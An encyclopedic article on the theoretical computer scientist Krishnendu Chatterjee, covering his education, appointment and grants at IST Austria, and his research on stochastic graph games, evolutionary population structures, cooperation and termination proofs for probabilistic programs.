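# Krishnendu Chatterjee: career and research, from graph games to verified neural network controllers

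## Education, appointments and grants

Krishnendu Chatterjee (born 1978) is an Indian theoretical computer scientist and a professor at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA, called IST Austria until 2022) in Klosterneuburg, near Vienna. He studies how to prove that hardware and software behave correctly, especially when chance affects the outcome or several parties with conflicting aims act on the same system. Much of his work uses graph games, in which players move a token along the edges of a graph and the token's path determines who wins. He has also applied game theory to evolution, and since about 2019 he and his co-authors have worked on mathematical guarantees for neural network controllers.

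### Verification and its models

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property. Testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try, so it can miss rare errors. In its summary of one of Chatterjee's projects, FWF, the Austrian Science Fund, cites the Pentium bug (a flaw in an Intel chip that made some divisions come out wrong) and the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket. To verify a system, a researcher first models it as a graph. Each vertex is a state the system can be in, each edge is a possible step, and each path is a possible behaviour. An algorithm then compares the graph with a specification, which describes the acceptable behaviours.

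Many of these systems are reactive systems, meaning hardware or software that continually responds to its environment, such as a lift controller or an operating system. They are not meant to stop and return an answer, so the properties of interest concern infinite paths, for example "every request is eventually answered".

A Markov chain models a system that moves between states at random, where the odds of each next state depend only on the present one. Suppose a device sends a message over a channel that delivers it half the time and otherwise returns it to be sent again. The message then arrives with probability 1, after two attempts on average. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a decision-maker, who picks an action in each state, and the odds of the next state depend on that action. Suppose the device also has a second channel, which delivers the message nine times in ten but otherwise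 destroys it. A device that always picks the first channel still succeeds with probability 1, while one that picks the second succeeds with probability 0.9 but needs only one attempt. Verifying an MDP usually means finding the highest or lowest probability of success over every possible rule for choosing actions.

These models are used in verification, control theory, artificial intelligence and operations research, as Badings (2025) notes in a doctoral thesis on stochastic systems. A system built from many components can have far more states than any computer can list. The University of Oxford calls this the state-space explosion problem in its description of a project on probabilistic verification. This is why Chatterjee proposes, in so many papers, a faster algorithm for a problem that researchers could already solve in principle.

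### Kharagpur, Berkeley and Santa Cruz

Chatterjee studied computer science and engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Kharagpur and won the President of India Gold Medal in 2001. According to his CV, the medal went to that year's best student across all of Kharagpur's honours degrees in technology and its architecture degrees. ISTA's *Chatterjee Group* lists the medal as "best IIT student of the year", which is too broad, since India has several IITs and his CV describes the medal as covering only Kharagpur.

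He then went to the University of California, Berkeley, where he earned a master's degree in May 2004 and a doctorate in December 2007. His adviser was Thomas Henzinger, a computer scientist from Linz who works on verification. In 2004 Henzinger moved his main post to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, but stayed on at Berkeley as an adjunct professor. Chatterjee's thesis, *Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, is about infinite games in which some moves are random.

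Chatterjee's thesis won two prizes, including Berkeley's David J. Sakrison Memorial Prize, which the university gives each year for a "truly outstanding and innovative" piece of written research. Chatterjee dates the prize to 2008, while ISTA dates it to 2007, possibly because he defended the thesis that year.

The other was the Ackermann Award, which the European Association for Computer Science Logic (EACSL) gives for outstanding dissertations in that field. According to EACSL's call for nominations, *ACKERMANN AWARD 2008*, universities had to have accepted the theses in 2006 or 2007, so a doctorate dated December 2007 only just qualified. The winner received a diploma, travel support, an invitation to present the thesis at the association's conference, and a published laudation. Makowsky and Niwinski (2008) published the jury's five-page report, *The Ackermann Award 2008*, in the conference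 proceedings. EACSL's *Previous Awards (old)* lists eight jury members, including the complexity theorist Alexander Razborov and the logician Johan van Benthem.

The Ackermann Award jury chose among nominated theses and could honour more than one, so IST Austria's description of the award as one for the best thesis worldwide in computer science logic is the institute's own interpretation. There were three winners in 2005, two in 2006 and three in 2007. EACSL's *ACKERMANN AWARD 2009* lists Chatterjee as the only winner for 2008, which is probably more telling than the institute's description.

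From February 2008 to May 2009 Chatterjee was a postdoctoral researcher with Luca de Alfaro at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He continued to work on games, including those in which both players choose their moves at the same time, the subject of *Qualitative Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008). He also worked on a system for estimating how far readers can trust Wikipedia. Its algorithms computed a reputation for each author and a trust value for the text of an article, using only the way articles changed over time, without human ratings. He brought this project to Austria, and the institute's first annual report lists it among his current work.

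### An institute with five professors

IST Austria was still very new when it hired Chatterjee. *From VISION to REALITY* (2009), published by the institute, begins its history with a proposal that the physicist Anton Zeilinger made at a conference in Alpbach in 2002. Four Austrian provinces bid to host the institute, and the government picked Klosterneuburg at the end of 2005. Zeilinger and two other early backers withdrew because they were unhappy with how the site was chosen, though Zeilinger later returned as a board member. Parliament passed the founding law in 2006. The first employee, an interim manager, started in March 2007, and builders began converting a former hospital into the campus that December. The first professor, the evolutionary biologist Nick Barton, arrived in the summer of 2008.

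IST Austria announced Chatterjee's appointment at the opening of its campus, in the press release *President Henzinger presents three new Professors* (2 June 2009). The annual report dates the opening to 1 June, so the release may have gone out a day late. The other two new professors were Herbert Edelsbrunner, a specialist in computational geometry, and the cell biologist Carl-Philipp Heisenberg. Together with Barton and Henzinger, this made five professors, of whom Chatterjee was the only assistant professor. He took up his post immediately, Edelsbrunner followed in August, and Heisenberg in February 2010. According to the release, DBLP, the standard index of computer science papers, listed 67 articles under Chatterjee's name about a year and a half after his doctorate.

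Chatterjee started at IST Austria three months before his former adviser, Henzinger, took office full time as its first president. IST Austria (2008) had announced Henzinger's appointment in December 2008, with full-time duties from 1 September 2009. Until then the executive committee of the board of trustees, under the physicist Haim Harari, acted as president, and Henzinger advised it. The institute also consulted several independent international experts on every professorial appointment. Henzinger could have influenced Chatterjee's appointment, but he was not yet running the institute. *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) gave IST Austria as Chatterjee's address and EPFL as Henzinger's. The third author, Florian Horn, was at CWI, a research centre in Amsterdam, and soon became Chatterjee's first postdoc.

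At the end of 2009 the campus had four research groups and about 20 scientists. Two of the groups, Chatterjee's and Henzinger's, worked on verification, so the field made up an unusually large share of the institute from the start.

His contract was tenure-track. Assistant professors at IST Austria led independent groups from the first day, chose their research topics, hired students and spent their own budgets, but their posts were temporary. Under IST Austria's rules, international experts would evaluate their scientific work, usually after five to seven years, and a positive verdict brought promotion to a permanent post regardless of the institute's finances. Chatterjee became professor on 1 April 2014, after four years and ten months, slightly ahead of that schedule. He was the second assistant professor to be promoted, as IST Austria's *Newsletter* (2014) reported. The cell biologist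 Michael Sixt had been promoted the previous autumn. By then the institute had 31 professors.

### Grants

Outside money mattered more at IST Austria than at an ordinary university. The federal government promised €290 million for 2007 to 2016, but would pay €95 million of that only to match money the institute raised elsewhere. The government also expected professors to bring in about a quarter of the budget, so every large grant both counted toward that share and brought in matching federal money.

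Chatterjee won three awards in 2011. Microsoft Research gave him one of its Faculty Fellowships, which go to outstanding young academics in computer science. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) approved project P23499, *Modern Graph Algorithmic Techniques in Formal Verification*, with €211,806 for September 2011 to August 2015. His partner was Monika Henzinger, an algorithms researcher at the University of Vienna, and their two institutions divided the project almost equally. Verification tools repeatedly run the same few graph algorithms, often on graphs that have changed only slightly since the last run. Algorithm designers had developed data structures for this situation, and randomised methods that speed up questions of connectivity, but hardly anyone in verification was using them. In its final report to the FWF, the project team wrote that it had found faster algorithms for several classical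 problems, in some cases breaking long-standing barriers.

Chatterjee's largest award that year was a Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funding body for basic research. In that round, 480 researchers across Europe shared just over €670 million, according to Science Business' *The ERC awards over €670M to 480 young research leaders*. ERC funding was common at IST Austria, where eight of the 20 professors had it by July 2011 (IST Austria, 2011). Chatterjee's grant, *Quantitative Graph Games* (number 279307), ran from 1 December 2011 to 30 November 2016. It was worth €1,163,111, according to Fabio Disconzi's *GRAPH GAMES*, a republished project record, compared with the round's average of about €1.4 million.

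According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the project was motivated by a gap in earlier theory, which had mostly treated Boolean and quantitative objectives separately. A Boolean objective is either met or not, such as the requirement that a brake controller always respond. A quantitative objective has a number attached, such as the energy the controller uses. An embedded system, running on a small battery or a slow chip, has to satisfy both at once. Chatterjee proposed to develop the theory of games that combine the two, find ways to handle very large graphs, look for uses in other disciplines, and extend the results to infinitely many states. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes progress on all four aims, as well as an unplanned advance that improved decades-old bounds for some basic graph games.

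Chatterjee won his second ERC award, a Consolidator Grant for established researchers, in December 2019. In the project, ForM-SMArt (number 863818), he moved from games in general to models that involve chance. CORDIS lists four aims: faster algorithms for finite probabilistic systems, and evidence of where faster ones are unlikely to exist; practical methods for analysing probabilistic programs, which draw random values as they run; algorithms for stochastic and evolutionary games; and new fields of application. When IST Austria (2019) announced the grant, Chatterjee said, "As models become more and more complex, we need better algorithmic approaches". He wanted faster solutions for the classical models and the first algorithmic solutions for newer problems, such as evolutionary games. His partners were at the University of Vienna and Harvard.

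Disconzi's *ForM-SMArt*, a copy of EU open data, lists the grant as €1,997,918, with a planned period of October 2020 to September 2025. ISTA's *Formal Methods for Stochastic Models* gives January 2021 to December 2025, so the actual start seems to have slipped by three months. The second reporting period in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* fits the later start, as it covers eighteen months from July 2022.

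None of the four aims mentions neural networks, but the publications listed in CORDIS's *Formal Methods for Stochastic Models* include a 2023 paper by Đorđe Žikelić, Mathias Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee on learning control policies with guarantees. Neural controllers fit the proposal only under "new application areas", so the group seems to have taken up this work later.

The large paper counts attached to these grants are a poor measure of what the grants funded. ISTA's *Quantitative Graph Games* lists 189 publications under the Starting Grant, including a journal article from 2025, nine years after the grant ended, and a geometry paper that Chatterjee did not write. The Austrian Science Fund's list of 100 publications includes a study of antibacterial compounds, which is surely a clerical error.

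### The research group

Under ISTA's model, research groups have five to 15 doctoral students and postdocs, and Chatterjee's has stayed near the lower end. His homepage lists four doctoral students and one postdoc as current members. One of the students, Ali Asadi, completed a thesis on stochastic games in 2026. The page also lists 11 former doctoral students, 16 former postdocs and 42 former interns. Six of the interns, including Asadi, returned to do doctorates with him.

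The theses cover a wider range of subjects than the group's name, "Computer-Aided Verification, Game Theory", might suggest. Johannes Reiter wrote on the evolution of cancer and won a Lower Austrian dissertation prize. Josef Tkadlec wrote on the role of graphs in evolution, and Laura Schmid on how cooperation arises when people have imperfect information about one another. In verification, Andreas Pavlogiannis and Amir Kafshdar Goharshady wrote on the analysis of programs, and Viktor Toman on the analysis of concurrent systems. Three of the 11 (Martin Chmelik, Goharshady and Žikelić) received the institute's prize for an outstanding doctoral thesis. Žikelić, who wrote on the verification and control of stochastic systems with infinitely many states, also shared an institute award for scientific achievement with Lechner, who co-wrote the controller papers.

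Several alumni stayed in research. Reiter and Pavlogiannis won Schrödinger Fellowships. Jan Křetínský, a former postdoc, is a professor at Masaryk University in Brno and in that role served on Badings's thesis committee. Former members still often write papers with Chatterjee. Tkadlec and Jakub Svoboda, another former student, published a paper with him in *Nature Communications* in 2026 on how a mutation's chance of taking over a population depends on differences in fitness.

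## Games on graphs, in verification and in evolution

### A controller as a winning strategy

Designing a controller means deciding in advance what a system will do in every situation it can reach. Graph games model this as a contest between the controller and its environment, which is everything the designer cannot control. A token moves along the edges of a graph. The controller chooses the next edge at some vertices, the environment chooses it at others, and a fixed probability distribution determines it at the rest. The controller wins if the token's path meets the specification, so a strategy that wins against every possible environment is a correct controller. Randour (2025) calls such a strategy a "formal blueprint for a real-world controller". Because the guarantee holds against the worst possible environment, it also covers real users and networks, which are seldom adversarial.

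Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, set out the theory as it stood when Chatterjee finished his doctorate. A strategy is a rule that takes the history of the game so far and returns the next move, or a probability for each possible move. A memoryless strategy looks only at the current vertex, so an engineer can implement it as a lookup table. The value of a vertex s is the highest probability of winning that the controller can guarantee from there, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing:

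Val(s) = sup over σ of inf over π of Pr(the path from s wins),

where σ ranges over the controller's strategies and π over the opponent's.

An omega-regular objective is a winning condition on infinite paths that a finite automaton can express. The standard form is the parity objective, in which each vertex has a whole-number priority and the controller wins if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, if a device handles one request at a time, vertices where a request is waiting can have priority 1 and all others priority 0. The controller wins if the device eventually answers every request, because 0 keeps recurring, and loses if some request waits forever, because from then on only 1 occurs.

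Values are easy to compute when the graph has no loops. Suppose that at vertex a the controller can either take a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.7 or pass the token to vertex b, where the opponent chooses between gambles that succeed with probability 0.9 and 0.6. The opponent will choose the 0.6 gamble, so b has value 0.6. The controller will therefore gamble at a, which has value 0.7.

If the opponent can send the token back to a instead of taking the 0.6 gamble, the two values depend on each other, with a = max(0.7, b) and b = min(0.9, a). Any common value from 0.7 to 0.9 solves both equations, but only 0.7 is right, because a token that circles forever never reaches the goal. When the aim is to reach a goal, the value is the smallest solution, or least fixed point. An algorithm can look for it by starting with 0 everywhere and applying the equations repeatedly, but when the loop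 involves chance, the results may get ever closer to the solution without reaching it. Parity objectives require nested smallest and largest solutions, which makes them much harder to solve.

### What the thesis proved

In his thesis, *Stochastic ω-Regular Games* (2007), Chatterjee studied how complicated a strategy has to be and how much computation it takes to find a game's value. The thesis covers parity and three other ways of writing omega-regular objectives. A Streett objective is a set of conditions such as "if requests of this type keep coming, so do answers". A Rabin objective is the complement of a Streett objective, and a Müller objective lists which sets of vertices may recur forever.

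For games in which the players take turns, Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger's main step was to remove chance by replacing each chance vertex with a small gadget in which the players make a few moves of their own. In a Rabin game, the controller can win the new game with certainty from exactly the vertices where it could win the old one with probability 1. Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla had already proved that memoryless strategies are enough for Rabin games without chance, so they are also enough for winning with probability 1 when chance is present.

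For other probabilities, the proof groups the vertices by value and alters the game so that the controller wins whenever chance can carry the token out of a group. A strategy that wins this altered game with probability 1 in every group is optimal in the original game, so memoryless strategies are enough for optimal play too. This also settles the complexity, because an algorithm can guess a memoryless strategy and check it in polynomial time against the Markov decision process that remains. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly, and coNP is the equivalent class for "no" answers. The hardest problems in a class are called complete.

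| Game | Objective | Earlier bound | Bound in the thesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn-based, with chance | Rabin | 3EXPTIME | NP-complete |
| Turn-based, with chance | Streett | 3EXPTIME | coNP-complete |
| Turn-based, with chance | Müller | 3EXPTIME | PSPACE-complete |
| Simultaneous moves, with chance | Parity | 3EXPTIME | PSPACE |
| Simultaneous moves, with chance | Rabin, Streett, Müller | 4EXPTIME | EXPSPACE |

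PSPACE limits an algorithm's memory to a polynomial in the size of the input, and EXPSPACE limits it to an exponential. 3EXPTIME allows a running time of three stacked exponentials, 2^(2^(2^n)), and 4EXPTIME allows four. The improvement is enormous, although an NP-complete problem can still take too long to solve on large inputs.

The parity result for simultaneous moves followed an incorrect 2006 claim by Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger that the problem of computing values in these games lies in both NP and coNP. In a footnote to their survey, Chatterjee and Henzinger correct this to PSPACE.

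When players move simultaneously, even a small game can require random choices and have no optimal strategy. In one such game, two players each raise their left or right hand at the same moment. The first player wins if the hands differ, and they play again if the hands match. An opponent who knows the first player's fixed plan can match it forever, but a first player who chooses by coin toss wins with probability 1. Under an added rule, the first player loses if both raise their right hands. The first player can then win with probability at least 0.99 by raising the right hand with probability 0.01 in each round. Reducing that 0.01 brings the probability of winning as close to 1 as desired, but no strategy guarantees a probability of 1.

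If the first player has to win such rounds infinitely often, the risk must shrink from one win to the next, so the strategy needs unlimited memory to count the wins. For the simpler aim of reaching a goal once, memoryless strategies can come arbitrarily close to the value. Game theorists already knew this, but Chatterjee found an elementary proof and used its techniques to design an algorithm.

Players' aims may also conflict only partly, as when two components of a system have separate specifications. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof that one exists in turn-based games relies on threats. Everyone follows an agreed plan, and if one player deviates, the others unite against that player. The thesis added the secure equilibrium, for players who want first to meet their own objective and then to make the other fail. At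 such an equilibrium, neither player can harm the other without also losing something. Chatterjee proved that turn-based games without chance always have a single best secure outcome, and gave algorithms to find it.

### Payoffs and strategy logic

Omega-regular objectives are Boolean, meaning that each path is either winning or losing. Games with quantitative objectives attach rewards to vertices or edges, and one player tries to maximize the payoff while the other tries to minimize it. Rewards that occur only finitely often do not affect the long-run average, or mean payoff, while a discounted sum gives earlier rewards more weight. A reward of 10 followed by zeros has an average of 0, and a reward of 1 at every step has an average of 1. With a discount factor of one half, the order reverses because the first sequence is worth 10 and the second is worth 2.

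The thesis already contained an exponential-time algorithm for long-run average (mean-payoff) games with simultaneous moves and chance. Under his first ERC grant, Chatterjee then studied the combination of parity and mean-payoff objectives. The two are closely related, because one can turn a parity game into a mean-payoff game by giving even priorities positive rewards and odd priorities negative ones, with rewards much larger in magnitude for lower priorities. The lowest priority on a cycle then determines whether the cycle's average is above or below zero.

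Strategy logic came from a different need. Earlier logics for games could express the statement that one player, or a coalition, can reach a goal whatever the others do. They could not express a Nash equilibrium, which compares several strategies. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026), in *A Look Back at Strategy Logic*, recall that their main new idea, in 2007, was to let formulas refer to strategies directly, with "there exists" and "for all" ranging over them. If W1(x, y) means that player 1 wins when the players use strategies x and y, then half of the condition for an equilibrium is:

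for every y1, if W1(y1, x2) holds, then W1(x1, x2) holds.

In other words, if player 1 can win against x2 with some other strategy, then x1 also wins against x2. The full definition adds the matching condition for player 2 and begins with "there exist x1 and x2".

Because the logic is so expressive, the time needed to check a formula can grow as a tower of exponentials, with one level for each switch between "there exists" and "for all". Formulas with a single switch can still express equilibria, and checking them takes doubly exponential time, the same as for the older logic ATL*. Other researchers later proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula, whether any system satisfies it.

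In their 2026 retrospective, written for a Test-of-Time Award from the CONCUR conference, Chatterjee and colleagues find it inelegant to recommend a restricted syntax just to limit computation, and still hope for a natural logic between ATL* and strategy logic that captures equilibria. They also defend their original choice of turn-based games. Games with simultaneous moves, such as stone-paper-scissors, can require random strategies, and once a logic allows those, even the existence of an equilibrium becomes undecidable.

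### Which complexity questions are still open

The survey by Chatterjee and Henzinger lists polynomial-time algorithms as its top open problems, first for parity games and then for turn-based games with chance. Parity games lie in both NP and coNP, which usually suggests that a fast algorithm exists. In 2017 Cristian Calude and colleagues found a quasipolynomial algorithm that takes roughly n to the power log n steps. For n = 1,000 that is about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for an algorithm that takes 2^n steps.

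*Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint, dated 25 September, that gives a deterministic quasipolynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games. In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of AI-generated mathematics, which Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, described as solving 372 major open problems. The strategy-recovery result matters for synthesis because a designer needs the strategy as well as the value, and knowing the values of a mean-payoff game does not make the strategy any easier to find.

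No polynomial-time algorithm is known yet. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) calls the existence of one a major open question for both kinds of game. It also describes all known deterministic algorithms as exponential in the worst case, which the OpenAI preprint contradicts for mean-payoff games. The paper proves that a variant of strategy iteration, a method that repeatedly improves a strategy by local changes, takes polynomial time on average when small random noise perturbs the input. This helps explain why strategy iteration works so well in practice. Earlier proofs covered only a restricted class of games.

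A fast algorithm for turn-based games with chance would also solve mean-payoff games, so solving games with chance is at least as hard. The reduction does not work in reverse, so the OpenAI algorithm does not automatically extend to games with chance. In *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility*, Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra (2024) reduced all these games to a single optimisation problem, which gives researchers another way to approach them.

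It is less clear whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time. *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) presents an algorithm that would solve them in O(n²(n + m)) time for n vertices and m edges. The claim does not seem to be generally accepted, and *Lasso Games* (2026) still places parity games only in NP ∩ coNP.

In a 2024 paper, Chatterjee, Asadi, Svoboda and Raimundo Saona gave a deterministic algorithm for discounted-sum games that runs in subexponential time when the weights are small whole numbers.

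### Populations as graphs

In Chatterjee's work on evolution, each vertex of the graph is an individual and the edges show where offspring can go. The basic model, the Moran process, picks one individual at each step to reproduce, with probability proportional to its fitness. The offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent, so the population size N stays constant. Fixation means that the descendants of a single mutant take over the whole population.

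In a well-mixed population, where anyone can replace anyone, a mutant type with relative fitness r is always r times as likely to gain an individual as to lose one. The number of mutants therefore follows a biased random walk, and the fixation probability is

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

With N = 10 and r = 1.1, this comes to about 0.148, compared with 0.1 for a neutral mutant. A mutant with a 10 per cent advantage still dies out about 85 times in 100.

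Some population structures improve these odds, and biologists call them amplifiers of selection. The simplest is a star, in which one central individual, the hub, is joined to all the others, the leaves. For a star with nine leaves, solving the equations of the Moran process with r = 1.1 gives a fixation probability of about 0.182 for a mutant that starts in a random position, while a neutral mutant still has 0.1. A leaf's descendants have to take over the hub and then spread from it, so the fitness advantage counts twice. As the star grows, the probability tends to 1 − 1/r², or 0.174, compared with 0.091 in a large well-mixed population. But a mutant that starts in the hub of the ten-member star has only about a 0.024 chance, because its neighbours soon replace it.

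In 2018, Pavlogiannis, Tkadlec, Chatterjee and the Harvard biologist Martin Nowak constructed population structures on which a mutant's chance of fixation approaches 1 as the population grows, however small the mutant's advantage. Orbiter's *Math Shows How to Ensure Evolution* suggests a use in biotechnology, but adds that nobody has yet checked the result against nature.

Whether a structure amplifies selection also depends on details of the model. Many structures that amplify selection when reproduction comes first suppress it when an individual first dies at random and its neighbours then compete for the empty place. In 2024 Svoboda, Soham Joshi, Tkadlec and Chatterjee found networks that amplify selection under both rules, for relative fitness between 1 and 1.2.

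A more serious limit is that these models follow one mutation at a time, whereas real populations keep producing new ones, many of them harmful. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Which Population Structures Maximize Evolutionary Fitness?*, structures that strengthen selection do not necessarily raise fitness in the long run, and preventing harmful mutations from becoming established matters more.

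Fitness can also vary from place to place. For example, antibiotic-sensitive bacteria do better farther from the drug. In *The effect of the fitness gradient on fixation probability*, Svoboda, Nemati and colleagues (2026) placed N individuals on a line and let the mutants' fitness rise evenly from 1 − s at one end to 1 + s at the other. Residents have fitness 1 everywhere, so the mutants have no advantage on average. Earlier work on well-mixed populations suggested that such variation hurts mutants.

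On a line, the effect of the variation depends on the population size N and the steepness of the gradient. In computations for populations of up to about 100, the variation hurt mutants when N was 3 or 5. From N = 9 upwards, a gentle gradient helped them and a steep one hurt them. With 33 individuals, the fixation probability peaked at s ≈ 0.4 and fell below the neutral 1/N at s ≈ 0.6. Under a gentle gradient, mutants that start near the favourable end do well enough to make up for the poor prospects of those that start elsewhere. Under a steep gradient, their descendants cannot take over the hostile end.

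Svoboda and colleagues also proved bounds for three ranges:

- For s up to 1/N, the fixation probability stays between 1/(2N) and 2/N.
- For s between 1/N and 3/(4√N), it lies between s/500 and 2s.
- For s of at least √(20(k + 1) log N / N), it is at most 1/N^k, for any k ≥ 1.

The bounds establish how fixation probability scales in very large populations, but the factor of 500 is so loose that the guaranteed minimum in the middle range exceeds the neutral value of 1/N only when N is above about 440,000. For populations smaller than that but larger than those in the computations, an increase is very likely, but these bounds do not prove it. The model also assumes a straight-line gradient that affects only the mutants. The paper's suggestion that a gentle gradient could help drug-sensitive bacteria displace resistant ones is therefore a hypothesis to test in experiments.

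### Cooperation when the game can change

Chatterjee, Nowak and Christian Hilbe, who studies the evolution of social behaviour, have also used stochastic games to investigate when selfish individuals cooperate. In the usual model, two players meet repeatedly, and each can give up something to bring the other a larger benefit. In *Evolution of Cooperation in Stochastic Games*, published in *Nature* in 2018, Hilbe, Štěpán Šimsa, Chatterjee and Nowak let the players' choices change the game itself, much as overfishing leaves less to catch.

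For example, suppose cooperation costs a player 1 and gives the partner 1.8 in a rich state or 1.2 in a poor one. Both players cooperate after a round in which they made the same choice, and defect otherwise. If the state is always rich, a player who defects once earns 1.8 and then 0 before cooperation resumes, which is more than the 1.6 from two rounds of mutual cooperation. Defecting once also earns more if the state is always poor, 1.2 compared with 0.4 over the same two rounds.

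Now suppose that mutual cooperation leads to the rich state and anything else leads to the poor one. A player who defects in the rich state earns 1.8, then 0, then 0.2 as mutual cooperation returns the pair to the rich state. The total over three rounds is 2.0, compared with 2.4 for steady cooperation, so defecting is no longer worthwhile, although it would be in either state alone.

The calculation assumes that players never make mistakes and value future rounds as much as the present one. In the evolutionary models, strategies spread because individuals copy those who earn more, and the strategies usually depend only on the last round. In a 2023 paper, Maria Kleshnina, Hilbe, Šimsa, Chatterjee and Nowak examined how knowing the current state of the game affects cooperation. In some games cooperation evolved only when players had that information, but in others it was most common when they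 didn't.

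## Proving properties of probabilistic programs

The algorithms for graph games in Chatterjee's thesis work on graphs with finitely many vertices. A program with even one variable that can take any whole-number value has infinitely many states, so no algorithm can examine them all one by one. Chatterjee and his co-authors therefore looked for certificates, which are functions of a program's variables that must satisfy conditions a computer can check for all states at once.

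A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also draw random values, for instance by tossing a coin to decide which line to run next. Randomised algorithms, network protocols and robot planning use such programs. Chatterjee, Fu and Novotný write in *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs with Martingales* that the basic question about any program is whether it terminates, or stops.

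### Two questions about stopping

A program that tosses a coin until it lands heads could run forever, but the probability of that is zero. Researchers therefore ask whether a probabilistic program stops with probability 1 and whether its expected running time is finite. A finite expected running time implies that the program stops with probability 1, but the reverse is not true.

Suppose a counter starts at 10 and the program stops when it reaches 0. If each step lowers the counter by 1 with probability 3/4 and raises it by 1 with probability 1/4, the counter falls by 1/2 per step on average and soon reaches 0. If the two moves are equally likely, the counter still reaches 0 with probability 1, but the expected time is infinite. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) use this classical result as an example. To see why it holds, suppose the program also stops when the counter reaches some number n greater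 than 10. With equally likely moves, the program then takes 10(n − 10) steps on average to stop. This average grows without limit as n grows, and removing the second stopping point cannot shorten the run.

### Ranking supermartingales

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value, such as a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. A ranking supermartingale (RSM) is a function V of the program's state that is never negative and falls in expectation by at least a fixed amount ε > 0 per step until the program stops:

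E[V(next state)] ≤ V(present state) − ε.

Since V cannot go below 0, its total expected fall cannot exceed its starting value. The expected number of steps is therefore at most V(start)/ε. For the counter that tends to fall, V(x) = x works with ε = 1/2, so the expected time from 10 is at most 20 steps. The fair counter has no RSM, because its expected time is infinite and an RSM would prove it finite.

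In *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales* (2013), Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced ranking supermartingales (RSMs) to prove that probabilistic programs stop, and gave a method for finding them automatically. They also noted that RSMs cannot prove that a fair random walk stops. Chatterjee's group built on this work.

### How a computer finds an RSM

One of Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan's examples is a race in which a tortoise starts at position t = 30 and a hare at h = 0. In each round the tortoise advances by 1, while the hare has a 1/2 chance of jumping a random distance between 0 and 10. The program stops when the hare is ahead. The search for an RSM has four steps:

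1. Choose a template with unknown coefficients, here V = a·h + b·t + c.
2. Write down the conditions. The hare gains 2.5 per round on average, so V changes by 2.5a + b, which must be at most −ε. V must also be nonnegative in every state the program can reach. A separate analysis supplies an invariant, a condition that holds in all those states. Here it includes h ≤ t + 9, because the hare's last jump can put it at most 9 ahead.
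3. Remove the words "in every state", which stand for infinitely many inequalities. Farkas' lemma says that a linear inequality follows from a consistent list of others exactly when adding nonnegative multiples of them gives an inequality at least as strong. The multiples become extra unknowns in a finite list of constraints.
4. Give the constraints to a solver. One solution is V = t − h + 9, which falls by 1.5 per round.

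V starts at 39, so the race lasts at most 26 rounds on average.

### Adversaries and polynomial templates

Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan's method allowed only uncertainty that comes from chance. Many models also contain choices with no known probabilities, such as a user's input. To be safe, analysts assume that an adversary makes these choices. A designer may also leave some choices open for an algorithm to fill in helpfully. In *Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* (2015), Chatterjee, Fu and colleagues treated such a program as a stochastic game between the adversary and the designer. The RSM condition must then hold for the adversary's worst choice and for at least one of the designer's options.

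For affine programs, which use only linear expressions, the algorithm takes polynomial time when there is an adversary but no open design choices. Open design choices make the problem NP-hard, even without randomness. Given an invariant, the algorithm finds a linear ranking supermartingale whenever one exists for that invariant, but many programs that stop have none.

One benchmark was a queue that receives 0.75 new tasks per round on average. An urgent task takes one step but has a 1/8 chance of creating another task, while a standard task takes two steps. An adversary decides which type comes next. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the expected number of steps to empty the queue is at most 40 when it starts with 5 tasks, and at most about 173 when it starts with 25. For a random walk that moves towards 0 with probability 0.7, the bounds were 46 program steps from 5 and 196 from 25.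 Computing each bound took at most 0.02 seconds. Both the bounds and the true expected times grow linearly with the distance from the goal.

Linear templates fail on some simple programs. Suppose a gambler bets 1 per round and stops at 0 or 11. In each round, an adversary picks either a fair bet or one that the gambler loses with probability 0.51. A fair bet leaves the expected value of any linear function unchanged, so no linear RSM exists. The quadratic V(x) = x(11 − x) works because it falls by exactly 1 in expectation under the fair bet and by at least 0.82 under the other. If the gambler starts with 5, V starts at 30, so play lasts at most 37 rounds on average.

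Chatterjee, Fu and Goharshady (2016) used this example in *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs through Positivstellensatz's* to show how to find polynomial RSMs. Farkas' lemma covers only linear inequalities, so they replaced it with theorems from algebra, each called a Positivstellensatz, about polynomials that are positive on a region. By Handelman's theorem, for instance, any polynomial that is positive on a bounded region with linear boundaries is a sum of products of the boundary expressions, with nonnegative weights. The gambler's V is already such a product, since x ≥ 0 and 11 − x ≥ 0 define the region.

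Chatterjee and colleagues call the method semi-complete. On suitable bounded regions, the theorems guarantee that the required sum exists but do not specify the degree it needs. A search that stops at degree 2 or 4 can therefore miss a valid RSM, so failing to find one proves nothing about the program.

If V changes by at most a bounded amount per step, V also gives an upper bound on the probability of very long runs. For the gambler who starts at 5, the paper bounds the expected time by 151 program steps and the probability of exceeding 50,000 steps by about 0.0013 per cent. The expected time alone would give a weaker bound of 0.3 per cent on that probability.

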